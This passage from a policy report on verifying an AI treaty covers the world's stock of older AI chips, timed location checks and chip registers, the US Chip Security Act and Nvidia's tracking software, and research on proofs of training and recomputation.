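| Doubling every 10 months | 44% | 19% | 8% |
| 2.6-fold a year (latest figure) | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3-fold a year | 30% | 9% | 3% |

Assuming that no chips retire makes little difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves out retirements, because recent sales are so large that older chips make up a small part of the total. Any retirements would make the older chips' share fall faster.

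More importantly, manufacturers switch production to new chips gradually. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 200,000 of its new B200 chips and about 680,000 of the older H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2024. If the B200 alone had contained secure attestation, most of the chips sold that quarter would still have added to the stock without it. Replacing that stock would therefore take longer than the table suggests.

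The worldwide average could also mislead negotiators. Export controls prevent some countries from buying the newest American chips, so those countries might keep old chips in important roles for longer. Petrie and Aarne mention this as a reason to develop add-on devices. For a treaty between the United States and China, negotiators would need to do the calculation separately for each country.

#### What the old chips could still do

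A small share of the world's AI computing power can still be a large amount. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips had the combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. At the latest growth rate, that stock would be about 6% of the total by January 2029, but all of it would still exist except for chips that had failed or been scrapped.

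Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. If a training run achieves a fifth of that rate, 150,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 run in a little over three months:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days.

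That is 1% of the January 2026 stock. A state would have to gather the chips or connect them over long distances, and hide the effort. But replacing 94% of the world's computing power would not by itself rule out a training run of that size on old chips.

If the treaty aimed to stop a state from secretly overtaking its rivals, a stock of old chips would matter less as the leading projects grew. The absolute number of old chips would matter more if the aim was to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed level of danger. Better training methods would also let the same chips produce more capable models over time.

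Delay also increases the amount of older hardware that would need added devices or some other form of monitoring. If total computing power continued to grow 2.6-fold a year from 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, a complete switch to secure chips in January 2027 would leave about 39 million H100-equivalents of older hardware. Waiting until January 2028 would leave about 101 million.

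## Chip location checks and chip registers

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. American officials and legislators therefore want to know where a chip goes after its sale. Unlike most tools for an AI treaty, location verification already has a government that wants to use it. But the United States wants it to enforce its own export rules, which target China, the most likely partner in a treaty.

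### Timing a chip's reply

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. As in attestation, a server sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs and returns. The server is at a known place, and its operator times the round trip on the server's clock, so nobody has to trust the chip's.

In that time the signal covered the distance twice, and the chip also spent a moment signing. The round trip therefore sets an upper limit:

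distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second.

The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. Delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never nearer. One fast reply is enough to set the limit, so the operator can repeat the test many times and use the shortest reply time.

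Inspectors who suspect that a state is cheating should assume a faster signal. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at about 300,000 km per second, and at that speed the same 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

| Round-trip time | Limit for a signal in fibre | Limit at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 ms | 30 km | 45 km |
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
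| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

The limit must be tighter when the server is near a border. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore rules out the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so the same reply to a server there would not show which side of the border the chip was on. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

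A failed location check proves little, because the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected, or a busy network may have delayed its reply. *Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026) therefore expects the checks to produce leads that physical inspections would follow up.

A state that extracted a chip's private key could also fake the chip's location by putting the key in an ordinary computer in Singapore and running the chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every test. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

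### What a register adds

The operator of the location checks would use a chip register to know which chips should respond, and from where. Without one, nobody would notice that a chip was not responding if nobody had thought to test it. The register also depends on checks or inspections, since without them it only lists what owners have declared.

Scher and Thiergart would build the chip register by monitoring the factories that make the chips, or by combining declarations with inspections. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few companies make advanced chips, while developers might spread a training run across many small sites.

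Keeping the register accurate is harder than starting it, because owners resell chips. CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however many times the chip changes hands. The body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls), the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET would also have a third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours compulsory location checks, says chip companies have such a conflict because they profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up.

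CSET's researchers judged timed checks more robust than several alternatives, including video inspections, inventory software and having owners post chips in for examination. They thought physical inspections were the other feasible method, but their cost rises faster as the number of chips grows.

### From proposal to compulsory software

Researchers had set out the basic idea of remote location checks by 2024. Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 review cites four papers from that year on the chip security these checks would need. On 15 May 2025, eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to add location verification to AI chips before exporting them (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification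 to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern".

China reacted before any of this became law. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less advanced AI chip it sold there. According to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), the regulator said that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips, and that American experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. An English translation of the notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) also mentions "backdoors" (hidden means of access) but identifies no specific flaw.

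Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, the company argued that building backdoors and kill switches into hardware would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for itself. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in the chip. Nvidia did not object to optional monitoring software that customers controlled.

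By December 2025, Nvidia had written software that estimates which country its chips are in, using their confidential computing features and the delay in their communication with servers. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the company confirmed the software's existence on 10 December, after demonstrating it privately for some months. In *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* (2025), Nvidia presented the product mainly as a way for data-centre operators to find faults and manage power use. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software could read data from the chips but not change how they worked, and Nvidia planned to publish the code that ran on customers' machines.

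The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require the software at "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. Nvidia gave no start date. At the time, the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions in use.

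Meanwhile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, the final text was still unpublished and the Act was not yet law.

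### Did export control shorten the lead time?

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of two to four years was probably too long for a basic version of the tool. Nvidia confirmed 13 months later, less than seven months after the bill's introduction, that it had working software.

The comparison makes the software look better than it should, because the estimate was for a check that could withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, which is harder to build. Nvidia relied on the commercial-grade security of chips already on sale. A treaty-grade version would still need much of the work that the estimate covers.

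Some of the progress would also have happened without the bill. Nvidia already had confidential computing, and operators of large data centres have their own reasons to monitor their chips. The CAIS Action Fund argues that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location requires "minimal technical change". If so, starting the research early could not have saved much time.

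Export control had a clearer effect on whether the software was installed. Nvidia's software was optional until smuggling prosecutions, new Commerce Department rules and a bill close to passage put pressure on the company. Nvidia could then insist that neoclouds install it, because they need Nvidia's chips. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software if doing so helped customers get approval for chips. Treaty negotiators would not have this leverage over a rival government.

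Industry resistance caused some delay. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not comment on his account. If Foster is right, there is some reason to doubt lead-time estimates from companies that oppose a rule. Haste also has risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location features could give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips.

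The demand also changed while companies were responding to it. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. An August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), allowed a year. The version that the House committee approved in March 2026 no longer required location-verification technology. The Commerce Department could accept other security mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive.

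In ten months, legislators went from requiring one kind of tool to accepting several, though their aim had not changed. A company that had built only a timed location check in 2025 might have found that its customers could satisfy the law with an audit instead. Nvidia ran less risk because its software had other uses. If terms can shift this much within one country's legislature, researchers working years before an international negotiation should expect larger changes.

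The bill's wording also does little to encourage better security. Both the August 2025 amendment and the committee's version call for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, which encourages companies to install what already exists and gives them no reason to spend years on a chip that could resist attack by a state. In the simple model, export control raised *s*, the speed of work before a treaty, mainly for a commercial-grade tool.

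### Could a treaty use the same system?

The American scheme covers the wrong places for a treaty between the United States and China. The Chip Security Act applies to chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country, so it leaves out chips that stay in American data centres. Nvidia's requirement also applies only outside the United States. A companion measure in the defence bill would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, so few such chips would enter China legally with tracking software installed. Coverage would be best in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

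| | Export control | A US–China treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has an exported chip left its approved location? | Are all of both sides' declared chips where they should be? |
| Chips covered | American chips abroad | American and Chinese chips, at home and abroad |
| Likely cheats | Smugglers and dishonest customers | Governments |
| Where the servers must be | Near approved customers | Near data centres in both countries |
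| Who must trust the results | The US government | Both governments |

A timed reply can only show that a chip is near a particular server, so the location of the servers matters. To enforce export rules, the United States needs servers near approved customers, in countries that mostly want to keep buying American chips. To check that chips remained in a declared data centre in Inner Mongolia or Texas, inspectors would need a trusted server close by, so each government would have to host equipment that the other side trusted.

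#### The case for reuse

The method itself favours neither side, because it relies on the speed of light and each government could run its own servers and compare results. Nvidia planned to publish the code that runs on customers' machines, which would let foreign engineers examine that part of the system.

Export enforcement and treaty verification could also share costs. CSET judges the expense of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". If export enforcement budgets had already covered the first servers, the record-keeping and several years of fixing faults, treaty members would only have to pay for extending and strengthening the system.

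Covering third countries would also be valuable, because a treaty that limited training would have to account for chips that either side could rent abroad, and the American scheme tracks those chips best. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep AI chips concentrated in fewer countries, so fewer governments would need to take part in a treaty.

The Institute for Progress sees no conflict between the two aims. In August 2026 it recommended that the Commerce Department track sales of American chips, and that the United States and China prepare verification measures together. However, it listed sales tracking among measures to extend the American lead in AI, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that this is what the tracking is for.

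#### The case against reuse

The H20 dispute is the most direct evidence on how China would respond. China's regulator summoned Nvidia while location verification was still a proposal in Congress, more than four months before Nvidia confirmed that it had such software. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested using domestic ones in sensitive positions. In August 2025 the authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

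Fear of tracking was probably not the only reason. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after American officials described the chip as outdated and said selling it could hold back Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. Beijing also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases. Tracking gave China grounds for a public complaint, but the episode doesn't show how many sales Nvidia lost because of it.

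Later events would not have reassured Beijing. In August 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring software as optional for customers, but fifteen months later it made such software compulsory for some of them. Reading a chip's location is very different from switching the chip off, and Nvidia says its chips have no remote kill switch. A cautious government might still wonder what a later update would do and whether it could refuse the update.

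Who controls the system is as serious a problem as the software. Under CSET's proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security would certify whoever ran the servers. That makes sense for enforcing American law, but China could not check that the operator reported honestly or that the register included every American chip. China's opposition has also continued since the H20 dispute. In July 2026, senators moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export measures into the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

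Chinese chips are the largest gap in American chip tracking. An American register can't include the chips Huawei makes and sells in China, and Nvidia's software doesn't run on them. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the Chinese government as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips. If tracking encourages Chinese buyers to choose domestic chips, the American scheme will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power. Export enforcement could then improve tracking technology while making a complete register harder to achieve.

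A treaty is more likely to be able to reuse the method, the experience and perhaps some of the code than the whole American system. Chinese manufacturers could build the same signed reply into their own chips, and a body acceptable to both governments could run the servers. Export enforcement is unlikely to produce much of this, because the United States does not need China's trust to police its own exports.

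Registers offer more scope for early work because each government could start one alone. A government that wanted to keep its list secret could publish a hash of it every few months, using the same kind of function as attestation. If it later disclosed the lists under an agreement, the other side could confirm that nobody had changed them since the hashes were published. The hashes would not prove that the original lists were complete, so inspectors would still have to compare the lists with factory output and sales records while those records and the people who kept them were available.

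## Proofs of training and recomputation

Registers and location checks can show where AI chips are, but not what a developer trained on them. An agreement that limited training would also need evidence that a model came from the declared data, code and computation. Researchers have published work on such evidence since 2021, so it is possible to measure how long the research takes rather than estimate it.

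Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The training program takes a small batch of data, calculates how to change each weight so that the model would do slightly better on that batch, and makes the changes. It repeats this step thousands or millions of times. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault.

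### Training logs as evidence

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using checkpoints as evidence. They did not have treaties in mind. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it, and they wanted companies that outsource training to be able to check the work. Their method has four steps:

1. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the settings and the data used in every step.
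2. The trainer encrypts, signs and timestamps this log, so that nobody else can claim it.
3. The checker tests whether the weights in the first checkpoint look random, as they should before training.
4. The checker picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the recorded steps from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one.

The comparison has to allow for some numerical noise, because AI chips round their results and do not always add numbers in the same order, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers. The team tested two image-recognition networks, the larger being ResNet-50, with about 23 million weights. Repeating a single step of the smaller network's training produced an error of about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models, but repeating the whole run produced an error of about 95% of that distance. A checker therefore has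 to rerun short segments and compare each one separately.

Making the log takes little extra work, because developers save checkpoints anyway. Its size is roughly the model's size multiplied by the number of checkpoints. For ResNet-50, saving one checkpoint for each of 200 passes through the data would take about 18 gigabytes. Checking the log takes as long as rerunning the chosen steps. To save time, the team suggested rerunning only the steps that changed the weights most, since they expected a forged log to contain unusually large jumps.

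Seventeen months later, all seven of these researchers and a new co-author showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) that people could forge the logs. Another group's earlier attack worked only if the checker chose lax settings, but the new attacks worked across different settings and took much less computation. The allowance for noise left room for false steps, and the rule of checking the largest changes let a forger decide which steps the checker would rerun. The researchers concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theoretical understanding of how training works. For example, it was not known whether someone who already had the finished weights could invent a plausible training history with less computation than training the model would take.

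### From stolen models to treaties

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to agreements between states. This made the problem harder. A thief who forges a log wants to spend less than the original training cost, but a state might gladly spend twice as much to hide a violation. Shavit's scheme would work as follows:

1. Software built into each AI chip would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random times and keep a hash of each copy.
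2. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register, read the stored hashes, and ask for the transcript that accounted for each one.
4. The two sides would test the transcript by rerunning parts of it.

Shavit calculated how many inspections the scheme would need but did not test it on a model. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year worldwide. If each inspector checked 1,000 a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. For a training run of fixed size, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the world's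 total computing power.

The scheme depends on a reliable way to detect false transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem. Four months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a partial solution that added two checks to the earlier method.

One check requires the trainer to calculate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the data, rather than choose them freely. Changing a single item of data changes both, so a cheater cannot easily work backwards from a finished model to a false list of data.

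The other check uses memorisation. Just after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text better than similar text it has not yet seen. If the model does not show this effect on the declared data at the declared point in training, the checker has reason to suspect the transcript and can rerun that segment of training.

The team trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 124 million weights and saved 18 checkpoints, which would take up about 9 gigabytes. They also found the memorisation effect in published checkpoints of other models with up to 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in larger models. The new tests needed only 1.3% of the computation used in training, not counting any reruns.

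These methods still had important gaps. A cheater could add a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments without being detected. The protocol also did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody can fix the data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to train leading models, so a treaty on training would have to cover it.

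### How recomputation would work

Recomputation can also serve as a check on its own. The developer first hands over hashes of its logs, and the checker then chooses segments at random. The two sides rerun those segments and compare the results, allowing for noise. The order matters because a developer who knew the choice beforehand could falsify only the segments that would not be checked.

Suppose the checker reruns each segment with probability *f*, and the developer has falsified *k* segments. The chance of catching at least one is

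1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If the checker reruns 1% of segments and the developer has falsified 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

| Falsified segments (*k*) | Chance of detection if 1% are rerun | Chance of detection if 5% are rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so shorter segments improve detection without adding computation. Suppose a developer falsifies 3% of a run. If the log has 1,000 segments, 30 are false, and rerunning 1% of the segments catches the developer only 26% of the time. If the run is divided into 10,000 segments instead, 300 are false and the chance of detection rises to 95%. Shorter segments require more storage, however, because each one adds a checkpoint. One copy of the 405 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3.1 takes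 about 810 gigabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would take 8.1 million gigabytes.

The formula also assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it. If the allowance for noise hid half of the false segments, the 95% chance of detection would fall to 78%. Making training exactly repeatable would solve this problem. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) exactly repeated the training of ResNet-50 and a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights across three types of Nvidia chip. They calculated at higher precision than necessary, rounded the results, and had the trainer share its rounding decisions with the checker.

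*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports that making training exactly repeatable added 1.6–8.2% to training time for a larger model, with 7 billion weights, on eight H100s. One common way of dividing very large models among chips remains a problem, because the existing settings that make it exactly repeatable slow communication between chips by 64–89%.

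#### The trusted facility

Rerunning segments requires the developer's data, code and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit therefore proposed a "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. It was an early version of Harack and colleagues' neutral data centre. The developer would bring the original files to the cluster, and software would confirm that they matched the hashes handed over earlier. The checker would learn whether the rerun succeeded without seeing the files.

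The size of this facility depends on the size of the training run. The largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 1,000 H100s could rerun 1% of that training in 11 days. Rerunning 1% of a run the size of Grok 4 would take 145 days with the same chips, or about two weeks with 10,000. At $30,000 each, 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, which a government could afford.

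The choice of chips could be a bigger problem than the cost. The facility has to reproduce the developer's calculations closely, so a developer that used specialised chips might have to supply some of them and persuade the other side that they were safe. Choi and colleagues suggest shrinking the facility by having the developer rerun a suspicious segment on its own machines and return more closely spaced checkpoints. The checker would repeat the request until the remaining piece was small enough to rerun independently.

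Recomputation tests only the work that a developer declares. A state could run secret training on the same chips between declared jobs, or declare code that hides a second purpose. Baker and colleagues list detecting such deceptive code and data as an unsolved problem, along with using network traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

### Proving training without revealing it

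A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. A developer could in principle use one to show that it had followed a declared training procedure, without taking its data or weights to a shared facility. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the usual method:

1. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of its data and weights, which prevents it from changing them later.
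2. It rewrites the training step as a very large set of equations in exact whole-number arithmetic.
3. It answers random challenges about those equations. If any equation is false, it will almost certainly fail.

Checking is fast because the two sides can reduce a huge calculation to a few questions. In a common technique called sumcheck, each round halves the problem, so a claim about the sum of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds to check. But the developer still has to process all billion numbers and account for every intermediate result. Chips designed for AI are also poorly suited to the arithmetic these proofs use.

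Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system called Kaizen and tested it on an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step. At that rate, even a short run of 10,000 steps would take 153 days to prove. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covered, because each new proof also confirmed the one before.

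By 2026, researchers had proved training steps for models more than a thousand times larger, but only for a limited kind of training. VeriLoRA, a system presented that year, works on models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It proves steps in a form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that leaves the original weights fixed and changes only a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that each proof takes 122–249 seconds on one chip, about 1,000 times as long as the training step. Another system, VFT, takes 17–31 seconds to prove a step on two to four chips, and the proof takes under 0.2 seconds to check. Its developers did not report the size of the model.

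Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judged it impractical to prove the training process for large language models, so *zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's test performance instead. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how well the model did. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. This kind of proof could be used in a treaty that required safety tests, but it would not help with a limit on training, because it does not verify the data or computation that produced the model.

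| Work | Largest model tested | Cost of producing the evidence | Cost of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 23 million weights | Saving checkpoints | Rerunning the chosen steps |
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million; 1 billion for memorisation alone | Saving checkpoints | 1.3% of training, plus any reruns |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | 0.1 seconds |
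| VeriLoRA, as reported by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion, changing only an add-on | 2–4 minutes per step | Milliseconds to seconds, as is usual for such proofs |

### The distance to a frontier training run

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. At the rate assumed above, the run would have taken about 67 days. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, the same chips would need 184 years to prove every step. Finishing the proofs in 67 days would require about 16 million H100s, roughly equal to the computing power of all the world's AI chips in January 2026.

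The true gap is probably larger than a factor of 1,000, because that figure comes from fine-tuning that changed only a small add-on, while full training changes every weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from Baker and colleagues, that proving takes about 500,000 times as much computation as training. At that rate the proofs would take about 92,000 years. Even if the factor were only 1,000, proving would have to become 10,000 times more efficient to add only a tenth to the computation needed for training.

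If a developer proved only a random sample of one step in every 10,000, and each proof took 1,000 times as much compute as the step itself, the proofs would add about 10% to the compute for the whole run. By the formula for recomputation, a checker would then have a 95% chance of catching a developer who had falsified about 30,000 steps, or 3%, of a million-step run. But if each proof took 500,000 times as much compute as the step, the same added compute would cover only one step in five million.

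Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose sampling within steps as well. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and model design before training, and hashes of intermediate results during it. The auditor would install devices that separately hash the traffic between servers, then choose steps at random and individual numbers within them. The developer would rerun those steps on its own chips and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the chosen numbers were correct. If an error affected 1% of the numbers in a calculation, checking 4,605 of them would leave about a 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of missing it.

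They estimate that this design would add 2–10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1, mostly to make the training exactly repeatable. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips. That would be mid-2029 if the work had begun at full speed when they published.

The estimate is optimistic, because the design still has 13 open problems. Its designers consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight. They write that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with even a million weights. They presumably mean with the rounded arithmetic that AI chips use, since Kaizen had already done it for 10 million weights with exact arithmetic. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and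 models that use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Several leading models are of this last kind, so the first working version would cover only part of what a treaty might limit.

### The 2026 pilots

Two groups were testing verification equipment on real AI hardware in 2026. One of them, Amodo, was building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with taps on the network connections. It also had projects on measuring power and on wiping a chip's memory so that no secrets remain after a check.

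Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team was trying to defeat the verification methods there. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones, which should make any successes more credible. Amodo's account of the two projects, from after July 2026, reports no results from either.

Together the pilots provide the trials and hostile testing that Baker and colleagues recommended. The pilots could show whether taps and reruns work together and how an attacker might defeat them, but not whether the system would work across a whole data centre, because a rack holds dozens of chips and the Llama 3.1 run used more than 16,000.

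### Hard science or too few people?

Some of the delay comes from scientific problems that more staff might not solve quickly. A guarantee that nobody can forge a training log depends on theory that Fang and colleagues found missing. Reinforcement learning is also difficult, because the strongest defence against false data relies on fixing the data beforehand. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains more generally that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is longer, often involves randomness, and makes each step depend on earlier ones.

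A treaty might not need a complete guarantee, though. Shavit points out that a developer would have to commit to its transcript before learning how the checker would test it, and that nuclear inspectors also keep some of their methods secret. A state might not risk cheating if it had a substantial chance of failing a test it had not foreseen.

Research on these proofs is also advancing. Ordinary proof systems need exact arithmetic, but AI chips round their results. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) gives a proof method for long chains of calculations in which both the prover and the checker round. The checker accepts an answer that is close enough to the exact result and almost certainly rejects one that is too far off. The result is theoretical and does not make proofs of training practical by itself. But five months earlier,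 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues had named this kind of mathematics as a promising way to make their own design more efficient.

Much of the remaining delay seems to come from a lack of people and money. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues class two of their three most urgent problems as engineering: making a key part of language-model training exactly repeatable at low cost, and matching network traffic to the calculations that produced it. Both have measurable targets, so more engineers could probably speed up the work.

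Research on faster hardware for zero-knowledge proofs shows the same lack of attention. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 representative designs and found that only three had reported tests on machine learning, all on an older type of network used mainly for images. Few of the field's engineers were working on AI models. The tests by Choi and colleagues were small for a similar reason. They ran all their experiments on four chips, so the size of their models reflects the hardware they had more than the limits of the method.

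The trusted facility needs money and political agreement. A government could build a small one now and practise on its own companies' models, but a facility for checking a rival's models would need that rival's approval.

| Part of the work | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|
| Provable protection against forged logs | Science |
| Covering reinforcement learning | Science |
| Proving rounded arithmetic at an acceptable cost | Science, with recent progress |
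| Exactly repeatable training on large clusters | Too few engineers |
| Network taps and analysis of their data | Too few engineers and realistic tests |
| Trusted facility | Money at first, then a rival's consent |

By December 2026, more than five and a half years had passed since the first proof-of-learning paper, and three years and nine months since Shavit's treaty design. The research had produced prototypes but no installed tool. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of one to five years for recomputation could still be right, because it assumed an emergency effort that never took place. If the zero-knowledge design meets its 2029 target, a proof of concept will have come more than six years after Shavit's proposal, and equipment for a treaty will still need to be manufactured and installed.

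No government was negotiating terms that required these tools during that time. The early work served owners of stolen models and companies that outsourced training. Neither needed protection against a state willing to spend more on forging a proof than on the training itself. Researchers quickly developed the basic method to meet this demand, but only a few worked on the harder problem of making it secure against such a state.

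## The training-compute threshold: a target that moved

Most verification proposals of 2023 and 2024 assumed that a treaty would limit the computation used to train a single large model. A compute threshold is this limit expressed as a number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Shavit's inspectors, for example, would look for training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and several of Scher and Thiergart's methods would show that no large run was under way. If a treaty limited something else, part of this work would not apply. The threshold's history since then is therefore evidence from within the AI field on whether early research prepares for the wrong terms.

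The assumption was reasonable when researchers made it. Ansari (2026) recalls in *Beyond Training* that the most advanced AI came from a few very long training runs at a few large laboratories. The number of operations used in training is also easier to measure than a model's abilities. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a draft treaty at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

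### The numbers in laws and in MIRI's draft

Legislators have used thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans. MIRI's draft would use them to ban training.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
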